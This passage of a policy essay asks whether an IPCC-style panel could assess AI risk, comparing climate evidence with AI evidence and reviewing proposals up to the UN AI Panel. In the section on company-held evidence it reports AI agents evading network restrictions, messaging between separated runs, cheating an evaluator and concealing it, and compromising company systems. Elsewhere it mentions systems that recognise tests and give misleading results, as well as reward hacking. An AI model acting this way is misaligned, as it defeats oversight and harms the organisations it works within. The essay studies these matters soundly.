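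Bommasani takes the close ties between reports and agreements as a sign of the panel's success. But the fact that agreements follow reports is weak evidence on its own. The panel reports every five to seven years and the climate talks meet every year, so almost any agreement will come after some report. The fourth assessment won the panel a share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, but two years later governments left Copenhagen without a binding treaty. The first report and the 1992 convention may also have had a common cause, since governments were already considering a climate convention when they created the panel and asked it to suggest elements for one.

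Better evidence comes from cases where a report changed what negotiators said or wrote. Carbon Brief notes that observers credit the fifth assessment with informing the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, describes how the sixth was used in the first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. He says IPCC authors attended the workshops, objected when countries made arguments that the evidence did not support, and gave a firm basis for the conclusion that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal.

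A political decision also created the demand for some of the IPCC's work. Small island states had campaigned for the 1.5°C limit on political grounds, and the Paris conference invited the IPCC to study it. The panel approved its special report on 1.5°C in October 2018 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025), almost three years after governments had adopted the goal.

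Researchers who study the panel tend to claim less for it than its admirers do. Kari De Pryck, who wrote *Governmental approval*, told Carbon Brief that expertise matters a great deal to the stocktake but will not "translate directly" into its outcome, because the process is political. Matti Goldberg, a former UNFCCC staff member, expects timely reports to put much more pressure on governments to be ambitious, but not to change their underlying calculations of interest. Pearce and Mahony say the panel has "undoubted symbolic power", but warn that applying its model to another issue can go wrong without close study of its role in climate science and politics. This evidence suggests that the IPCC helped determine what governments could credibly say and which targets they adopted, but that other factors determined whether they met those targets.

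### Emissions since 1990

Emissions have risen for most of the panel's existence. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, estimates that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose by around two-thirds, from roughly 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level for the first time. Reuters reports that UNEP has repeatedly said efforts to limit warming are falling short.

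Emissions might have risen further without the panel, and its mandate is to inform governments, which then decide, so these figures do not show that it failed. They are evidence against the common view that governments were slow to act mainly because they lacked an agreed statement of the science. Governments got one in 1990, and emissions did not slow soon afterwards. The obstacle was more likely the cost of cutting emissions and the dispute over who should pay, which an assessment can describe but not settle.

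### What the procedure costs

The steps that give the reports their authority also make them slow. Long cycles allow extensive review, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out, but they also leave governments relying on old assessments for years. Until the next reports appear, negotiators must use those from 2021 and 2022, which predate the first year above 1.5°C. The need for unanimous approval also encourages cautious wording, because any delegation can block a sentence.

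Poorer countries have a longer-standing complaint that they are underrepresented. Their researchers have less money and more trouble publishing in the journals that IPCC authors rely on, and some cannot take time off from paid jobs to write for the IPCC. Representation among authors has improved, and Reuters reports that just over half of the lead authors and editors for the seventh assessment come from developing economies or economies in transition. This has less effect on the literature they assess, which still comes disproportionately from rich countries.

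The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable involves both problems. It began in January 2024 in Istanbul, where governments agreed to publish a final synthesis in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three working group reports. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, told Reuters that this decision normally takes "a matter of minutes". Governments had failed six times to agree on the dates by October 2026, when Skea suspended a session in Addis Ababa. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained. Their dates for the report on limiting emissions ranged from September 2028 to July 2029. The second global stocktake ends in November 2028, so the choice determines whether the report can inform it.

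India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya are among the countries that want more time. They argue that a fast schedule shuts out scientists and officials from countries with fewer resources. Saudi Arabia also argues that the IPCC's mandate is broader than supplying the stocktake. European countries, small island states and many of the poorest countries are on the other side. Ministers from 35 governments wrote a letter criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

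De Pryck sees obstruction as well as legitimate concerns about inclusion. Inclusion is less likely to explain the whole dispute, because members of the Least Developed Countries group have some of the smallest delegations and still want the reports in time. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) also describes a compromise from Zambia that would keep the 2028 dates, avoid overlapping reviews and give developing countries more support. One form of support, paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one, could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. Governments did not adopt the idea.

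The dispute also threatened the panel's funding. The United States, its largest funder, left in January 2026, and the Addis Ababa meeting ended without a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting calls this a "serious funding crisis". At a virtual session in December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. Skea had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The IPCC said in a press release that work on all the planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

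### Has the panel reduced polarisation or fed it?

Defenders of the panel think shared approval leaves governments less to fight about. A delegation that has agreed to a summary line by line finds it awkward to dispute its findings in treaty talks a year later. Hare's description of the stocktake workshops fits this view. He also fears that if the next reports come too late for the stocktake, "so-called science" from other sources will fill the gap. Jozef Pecho, a Slovak climatologist who uses the reports in his work, told Reuters that there would be more room for cherry-picking.

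Critics reply that the reports' authority makes them worth fighting over. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia says the countries opposing the proposed timetable are largely the same ones that slowed or blocked UNFCCC talks on emission cuts. Russia's economy ministry makes the opposite accusation, that tying reports to negotiations risks using science to advance "a predetermined climate policy agenda". Many of the scholars whose work Mahony reviews doubt that anyone can separate science neatly from politics. If they are right, a rule of neutrality may encourage governments to present disputes over money and responsibility as disputes about models, deadlines or footnotes. The 2007 assessment also contained a damaging error, a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error gave opponents of climate policy an easy target and helped prompt an independent review of the panel's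 procedures in 2010.

Yao's observation suggests that the conflict mostly started outside the panel, since the same countries oppose each other in talks with different rules. The panel's procedure limited that conflict enough for rivals to approve common texts in all six assessments, which is a considerable achievement. It has done less about division within countries. The United States helped approve the summaries of all six assessments, but a later administration left the panel.

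## Can the evidence on AI risk be assessed as climate science is?

The IPCC's procedure led rival governments to approve common texts, but the panel also began with decades of public climate measurements and a physical theory that explained them. An AI panel could copy the procedure exactly and still produce little of value if the research on AI risk is too limited or too secret to assess. That possibility bears on premise 1, that AI resembles climate change in the features that made the IPCC useful, and on premise 3, that no difference cancels the benefit.

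Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop of experts in AI and international relations for *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They conclude that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national rivalries. They still recommend that the UN build an AI process much like the IPCC, because they think shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate.

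### A shared measure

In 1958 Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, and it is now above 420. A part per million means the same today as it did then, so anyone can compare reports written thirty years apart. Research groups in several countries calculate the global average temperature using partly different methods, and their results agree closely, so a government that distrusts American figures can use British or Japanese ones.

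AI researchers also have common tests, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score different systems. But systems improve so fast that benchmarks become too easy. GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, appeared in November 2023. GPT-4 answered 39% of them correctly, and human experts 65%. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten experts with doctorates on a selection of the same questions. Once the best systems score near the maximum, researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart. They then write a harder one, but have no exact way to convert scores on the old test into scores on the new one.

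A benchmark score also does not directly measure the risk of harm. Whether a system that answers biology questions well would help a novice make a pathogen depends on laboratory skill, materials and the system's safeguards. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI Panel, called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions that could carry out independent assessments "embryonic".

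Experts can assess evidence without reducing it to a single number, though. The IPCC's second working group covers damage to ecosystems, harvests and health, which have no common unit, and governments run a similar body for biodiversity. AI has no stable measure, which makes it harder to show a minister at a glance that a problem is growing, but experts can still review what researchers have found.

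### Evidence held by companies

Public agencies gather most climate data with weather stations, ocean buoys and satellites, and publish it, so the IPCC can rely mostly on public and academic research. AI is different, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI site. Industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and academia 15. In 2011, 42% of people with AI doctorates remained in academia, but by 2022 fewer than 20% did, and over 70% went into industry. So the companies have the data and employ many of the people best able to interpret it. The article also cites a review that found major developers publish almost no information about their systems' impacts.

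Climate history offers a partial parallel to AI developers' control over evidence. From the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists projected global warming quite accurately, but the company later cast doubt on the science in public. University researchers still reached the same results, because anyone can sample the atmosphere. Outsiders can test an AI system only when its developer releases it or gives them access, and they seldom see the records of its training.

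Outsiders depend heavily on companies' disclosures to assess AI risk, as one incident illustrates. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal) were working on cybersecurity tasks in OpenAI's training and evaluations. They got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The UN AI Panel assessed the incident in a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the panel would have had much less to assess. The panel also notes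 that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

Pouget and colleagues point out that AI researchers often publish important work without peer review because the field moves too quickly for it. A panel that accepted only peer-reviewed papers would therefore miss some of the newest evidence. If it also accepted company figures, it would have to decide how far to trust them, since firms consider their competitors and possible legal trouble when choosing what to disclose.

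Governments could reduce this difference by requiring companies to disclose more or by testing AI systems themselves, although the UN AI Panel reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems. Copying the IPCC would not help, because it has no power to demand data and has rarely needed that power.

### Agreement among scientists

Climate scientists still disagreed on some questions when the IPCC began. An international group had met at Villach in Austria in 1980 and 1985 to discuss signs of human-caused warming, but the IPCC did not conclude until 1995 that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Supporters of an AI panel can fairly say that the IPCC helped agreement to form, so it is a mistake to require agreement before creating a panel.

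Disagreement about AI, however, is wider and concerns more basic questions. Expert estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*. The wording of a question can also shift estimates by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. Yet a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. More than a third gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though most respondents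 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The most honoured researchers also disagree. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not, and he has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival.

Members of the UN AI Panel discussed some of the dispute in New York on 21 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had recently claimed that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, responded that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair and a Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people talk about AI risk as if it must be either apocalyptic or minor. The Straits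 Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* also quotes Bengio distinguishing what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence. He thinks experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

Bengio's distinction makes the disagreement look more manageable. Researchers can agree that the agents at OpenAI broke rules and hid what they did, and still disagree about what a much more capable agent would do. A panel can report the observed behavior with high confidence, but to assess what a much more capable agent would do, it needs a way to reason from current systems to future ones.

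### A theory that supports projection

Climate scientists base their projections on physics. In 1859 John Tyndall measured how gases such as carbon dioxide absorb heat, and modern climate models combine that effect with the physics of air, oceans and ice. The theory leaves a lot of uncertainty. In 1979 an American scientific committee estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave the same range in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. But even the wider range ruled out the possibility of no warming, and that was enough to justify planning.

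The nearest thing AI has to climate models is a set of empirical regularities called scaling laws. When developers train a language model with more computing power and data, its errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve. The curve helps companies decide how large a model to build, but they can't use it to predict at what point a model will become able to carry out a cyberattack on its own, or whether it will pursue goals its developer did not intend. Researchers have no widely accepted method for forecasting AI over the long term.

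The UN AI Panel has the beginnings of a causal account. In its press release on the September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions for loss of control: a system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He says all three came together that summer in a real system. The brief explains how training can produce such goals, for example through reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the people who designed the scoring wanted, or reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. Like the knowledge that fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, this account helps people look for the conditions and try to remove one, but it isn't enough to predict how often harm will occur. The brief gives no estimate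 of the probability or timing of severe loss of control.

The IPCC works out what would follow from different levels of emissions, without predicting which level people will choose. An AI panel could do the same for different rates of progress. It could suppose, for example, that capabilities keep growing at the present rate for three years, but it would then have to say how that would change the risk. Climate scientists use physics for this step. Without a comparable theory, the AI panel would be reporting expert judgement, which can be useful but is much easier for a government that dislikes the answer to reject.

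### An object that its makers can change

A developer can retrain an AI system, add a filter or withdraw the system within weeks, so a finding about it can be out of date before a panel has finished checking it. People also change the climate by changing their emissions, but the physics that connects emissions to warming stays the same whatever researchers publish.

AI systems can also behave differently when they are being tested. The UN AI Panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. In climate science, more measurement generally means better knowledge, but even a large set of AI safety tests may provide little evidence of safety if the system behaved well only because it had recognised them. In its September release, the panel also treats it as an open question whether today's safeguards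 will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

The best reply is to assess training methods and kinds of failure, which outlast any single product. Bengio does this when he says the incident raises serious questions about how developers currently train agents. If the fault lies in the method, replacing one model with another trained the same way won't remove it. The ability to change AI systems is also an advantage, because a company that accepts a panel's finding can act on it within months, whereas no government can quickly remove a century of emissions from the air.

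Suppose a panel reports a dangerous behaviour, developers train their systems not to show it, and it disappears from the next round of tests. The panel couldn't tell from the test results alone whether the training had solved the problem or the systems had learned to hide it better. Researchers would need other evidence, such as studies of a system's internal workings, but scientific understanding of those workings is still limited.

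### How fast a report goes out of date

The IPCC's assessment cycle takes five to seven years. By comparison, a study cited by the UN AI Panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Length here is roughly the time a human programmer would need. It is not the same as complexity, since a long task may consist of many easy steps.

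A six-year report cycle contains about 10 doublings if each takes seven months, and 18 if each takes four. A one-year cycle contains about 2 or 3. The table applies these rates to a system that can complete a one-hour task when the first report appears.

| Time between reports | Doublings, at 7 months each | Doublings, at 4 months each | Length of task by the next report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3 | About 3 to 8 hours |
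| 6 years | 10.3 | 18 | About 1,250 to 262,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last range runs from about seven and a half months of one person's work to about 130 years. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has recently risen by about 2.5 parts per million a year, which is less than 4% over six years. A climate negotiator who relies on a six-year-old report therefore has a slightly low figure for the main quantity, but someone who relied on a six-year-old report about AI would know almost nothing about what current systems can do.

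This arithmetic is not a forecast, because it assumes that the rate stays constant for six years. Shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow progress, and the use of AI in AI research could speed it up. The calculation also assumes that software tasks are a fair guide to other abilities, which they may not be. Success at programming is unusually easy to check, and the UN AI Panel notes that systems still have limitations in physical work and in complex projects with many steps. The largest leap is from capability to risk. Risk also depends on who uses a system and how well its safeguards work, so handling tasks eight times as long doesn't make a system eight times as dangerous.

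Even the slowest of these rates is a strong argument against reporting on capabilities only every six years. Other findings stay current for longer. The UN AI Panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, a share that will probably change over years rather than weeks. An explanation of how training leads to unwanted goals could also hold for several generations of models. Because findings go out of date at different rates, Pouget and colleagues recommend two separate processes. The UN would work closely with governments on broad reports over several years, while independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year.

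Faster reporting leaves less time for review. The IPCC's two rounds of review alone normally take at least sixteen weeks, which is nearly a full doubling at the faster rate. If a yearly AI report takes six months to write and check, its evidence will be eighteen months old just before the next one appears, a span of about 2.6 to 4.5 doublings. Short briefs between the annual reports can fill part of the gap. The September brief came out about two months after the events it describes, but as an "advance unedited version".

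### Acting before the evidence is clear

Faster reports help only when there is evidence to report. The UN AI Panel's *Preliminary Report* describes what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young but can't foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive.

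Governments face the same dilemma with climate change. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so a government that waits for severe damage before acting can no longer avoid further damage. But scientists could use physics to warn of the damage before it happened. The most convincing evidence that people could lose control of AI would be a severe case of it, which nobody wants to wait for.

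Environmental law addresses the dilemma with the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992 at the summit where they also opened the climate convention for signature. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. This rules out only one reason for delay, and a government may still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or achieve too little.

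Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. An AI developer would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it. The UN AI Panel states that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. Read strictly, the strong principle would therefore prohibit AI agents.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the standard objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which is that they give no guidance because every option carries risks. Banning a technology can also do serious harm, so the principle seems to prohibit both the technology and the ban. This objection applies with some force to AI. The UN AI Panel's examples of benefits include earlier detection of breast cancer and faster work on vaccines and antibiotic resistance, and a long delay could lead to deaths that these uses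 would have prevented. Another common objection is that the principle sets no standard for how much evidence makes a threat worth taking seriously, and if a conceivable disaster is enough, the principle applies to almost any technology.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to defend the precautionary principle by limiting it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, where some choices could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and where people care relatively little about the gains they would give up by playing safe. AI may meet the first two conditions but is unlikely to meet the third, since many people care a great deal about cures and economic growth. The argument can still support narrower measures that give up few of those gains, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents or to keep an agent off the open internet while it is being tested. The modest version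 of the principle in the Rio Declaration is enough to justify such measures if they are cost-effective.

According to the UN AI Panel's press release, its September brief does not predict severe loss of control, but neither does it treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that systems will stay controllable. This is close to the reasoning in the Rio Declaration, which also rejects uncertainty as a reason to relax. The declaration goes on to call for measures, while the panel's brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers without recommending any of them. An adviser who must not prescribe policy can hardly go further, because how much to pay for protection against an uncertain disaster depends on values as well as evidence.

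### The case against an IPCC for AI

Some critics think the IPCC is a bad model even for climate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank that has long opposed climate regulation, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* after the British summit of November 2023, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an agreement on an AI advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The paper repeats three criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic and play down uncertainty and positive trends, that pressure to conform marginalises sceptics, and that governments can fill author teams with scientists who share their ideology. The institute also fears that companies might eventually need an AI panel's approval before selling frontier models.

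The charge of pessimism is hard to sustain against the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues mention other critics who say it made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. The charge has more support in the case of AI. When representatives of thirty countries reviewed the interim version of a British-led scientific report on advanced AI in 2024, the Irish representative published a short dissent calling its general tone "excessively negative". The UN AI Panel wrote in its September release that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a dramatic phrase to use about a brief that gives no probabilities. But the panel also covers benefits at length in its July report, where it promises to weigh the data without undue bias in either direction.

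The IPCC's rules about competing views and the choice of authors offer some protection against the problems raised by the other two criticisms, but no guarantee, since governments elect the people who choose the authors. In AI, the experts' employers are a further source of bias. The UN AI Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, but a company executive who helps assess the risks of her employer's products has an obvious conflict of interest, which would tend to make a report too reassuring. The fear of pre-market approval concerns a different kind of body, since a panel that writes reports can't keep a product off the market unless governments give it that power.

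A better argument against copying the IPCC holds even if the panel was right about climate. Agreement is good evidence in a mature science, where researchers reached it after testing many alternatives, but in a young field it may show only that most people had the same training or read the same few papers. An official consensus could then steer money and attention away from a minority who later turn out to be right. Authors who have to agree on a text may also leave out the topics they understand least, even if those are the most important.

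The last of these has happened at the IPCC. In 2007 it projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because it thought the research too uncertain to support a figure. It said so in the report, but a reader who looked only at the range could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, that seeking agreement can hide the extreme possibilities that policymakers most need to know about. In 2013 the IPCC included some of the missing ice, and the top of its range rose to 82 centimetres. An AI report could easily leave out loss of control in the same way, since it is both the least understood of the main risks and possibly the worst.

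Supporters can reply that an assessment doesn't have to produce agreement. The UN AI Panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and its July report doesn't commit any member to every point in it. The British-led report went ahead with the Irish objection printed in it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* suggests that a consensus could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody knows. Recording disagreement answers much of the objection about immature science, because later researchers can take up a minority view that appears in the report. It would also have helped with the ice, if the assessment had explained what the more worried scientists expected and why.

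Recording disagreement does reduce the panel's influence somewhat. The IPCC's findings on the cause of warming were persuasive partly because its confidence rose from one report to the next. A minister who reads that experts disagree about AI can choose the experts she prefers, and a company that wants no new rules can quote the least worried ones. To be more useful, a report would have to include what each side expects to happen and which results would change its mind. The speed of AI development helps here. If two groups on an AI panel write down what they expect from the next generation of systems, the following year's report can show which group was closer, whereas climate scientists may wait decades to find out whether a projection was right.

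## Scientific panels for AI on the climate model

Since 2018, governments, company heads and researchers have drawn up at least seven designs for assessing AI, all modelled on the IPCC. None copies it completely. They differ in who appoints the experts, who approves the text, how often the experts report, what they cover, what company data they can see and who pays. At the IPCC, governments take part in nearly all of these decisions. Most designers of AI panels have given governments a smaller role because they feared delay and political interference, though government approval also makes IPCC reports awkward for governments to dismiss.

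### Plans from 2018 to 2023

In December 2018 France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, after President Macron had called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The United States was the only G7 country that refused to join, and it did so for more than a year because it feared that the panel would lead to heavy regulation. The body started work in June 2020 under a new name, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), with the United States as a member. It put more emphasis on practical projects than on assessment. Member governments nominated many of the experts, who wrote reports on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. Canada and France paid for the research centres that supported them. GPAI had no special access to company data.

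GPAI grew to include 28 countries and the EU, and in 2024 it became part of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. GPAI never produced a regular statement of what scientists knew about AI and where they disagreed. Pouget and colleagues trace the demand for a dedicated report on advanced AI to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when GPAI was more than two years old.

Two weeks before the British summit of November 2023, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that politicians could not regulate a technology they did not understand. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), led by computer scientists instead of diplomats or political appointees. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out the design in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven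 authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Suleyman, who was then running another AI company, Inflection. IPAIS would regularly evaluate AI and estimate when systems would reach particular milestones. It would cover only safety and security and have no regulatory power. The group wanted stable, independent funding but left open where it would come from.

Suleyman and Schmidt's proposed panel took less from the IPCC than its name suggests. IPCC authors summarise published research, whereas this panel would find out which AI models exist, what they can do and who is deploying them where. Much of that information is inside companies. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property to win their trust, so that they would report voluntarily and in detail, and would use public information where they refused. This might have worked for some companies, but the firms being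 assessed, two of them run by people who wrote the proposal, would have decided how much the panel learned about them.

A few months earlier, Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had outlined a Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The commission would keep governments as members, with all regions represented in its main decision-making bodies. Scientists would dominate its working groups and be clearly separated from officials acting for their states. It would study opportunities as well as risks, including the effect of regulation on innovation. Ho and his co-authors left open the frequency of its reports, its access to company data and its funding. They suggested that it could adopt line-by-line approval if legitimacy mattered most.

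The proposed commission would also do work that the IPCC leaves to others. A recent IPCC report had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, but there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. The commission would therefore hold conferences and publish research agendas to get the missing studies written.

Its inventors had serious doubts about it. They thought a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, because governments would nominate the experts and there would be no mature discipline to resist political pressure. They concluded that a smaller, less formal panel might do better. This is a good objection to premise 3, that no difference between the cases cancels the benefit. Governments that negotiated IPCC summaries were arguing over a large body of settled research, but governments that negotiate a text about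 AI may end up deciding questions that scientists haven't answered.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned a report without first creating an organisation to write it. Britain set the procedures itself, made Yoshua Bengio the chair and gave him full editorial control. An interim version was ready six months after the meeting, and the first full edition came out in early 2025.

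Governments nominate an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, and its members comment on drafts. An adviser can publish a dissent, as the Irish one did in 2024, but none has a veto. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), had advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts led by Bengio had full discretion over the content. The experts listed include people from universities, think tanks and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, supplies the secretariat.

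The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage them. It leaves out narrower tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. Its writers don't require sources to be peer-reviewed. According to Bommasani, they judge a source by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Under the original mandate, they had no way to use confidential company data or take public comments.

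The process is fast partly because few people can stop it, which also makes it depend heavily on one government and one chair. Pouget and colleagues also point out that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them high-income, and that many governments care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks. A minister in a country that took no part can easily regard the report as other countries' work.

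### Dividing the work, or giving it to a conference

Another reason Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports was that they thought no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They wanted officials to help draft the UN report because those officials could later use what they learned in other negotiations and in their own ministries.

Pouget and colleagues compared three ways for governments to take part. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary line by line. At its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, governments also approve summaries, but in less detail, and authors may use government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as journal articles. This has made its reports less consistent. Governments have the least control at UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where they supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them.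 Pouget and colleagues thought the UNSCEAR model would suit AI badly because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, which governments would certainly want to argue about with AI.

The yearly report would need a permanent host, and they found no ideal one. A network of national AI safety institutes would have technical skill but few members, and it might not include China. The OECD produces regular technical reports very well but has a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, has a wider membership but less secure funding. They also suggested that trusted intermediaries collect confidential company data and combine or anonymise it before scientists used it. Reporting duties and some legal protection could encourage companies to report accurately.

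They also warned against putting a purely technical, scientist-led panel inside the UN. Such a panel would have to cover so much else that it might pay too little attention to the worst risks, and it might still lack the acceptance that comes from involving governments. If only one process were possible, however, they thought a UN-led scientific report was probably the most practical choice.

Bommasani would leave governments out and have NeurIPS work towards a scientific consensus on AI. NeurIPS is the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024. He thinks the International AI Safety Report synthesises evidence better than any other effort, but when he wrote, before the UN AI Panel existed, he thought nobody was forming a consensus. He proposes to start cheaply, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of opinion before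 and after. Researchers would take part openly, without government nominations, and the conference would pay.

His examples are narrow technical questions. One is which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on, which matters because EU law requires some developers to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. Another is where a law should set the threshold for the models it covers. An American executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk. A conference of specialists seems a sensible place to settle these questions, and government delegates would have little to add.

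The proposal is weaker for questions on which companies have a lot to lose. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and industry employees hold positions in the conference's leadership. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage these conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, whereas the whole conference would have an interest in a finding that its sponsors' products are safe.

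### How the UN AI Panel works

UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology. They then spent almost a year on the panel's rules. The UN General Assembly adopted these without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

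The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, giving "due consideration" to names put forward by governments, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel must produce a summary report every year and can add thematic briefs. It assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy, and it does not cover military AI. Governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they do not approve the text of its reports.

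The resolution gives the panel no right to company data and provides little money. The secretariat must work "within existing resources", and the resolution invites states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The UN is also short of cash. When Guterres introduced the panel's report in July 2026, he began by telling reporters how unpaid dues had hamstrung the organisation, according to the UN's automatic transcript.

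Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and a loose link to the panel for giving administrative and procedural guidance. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance because those agencies compete for mandates and donors. They therefore limited the UN to logistical support and spread that work across several agencies.

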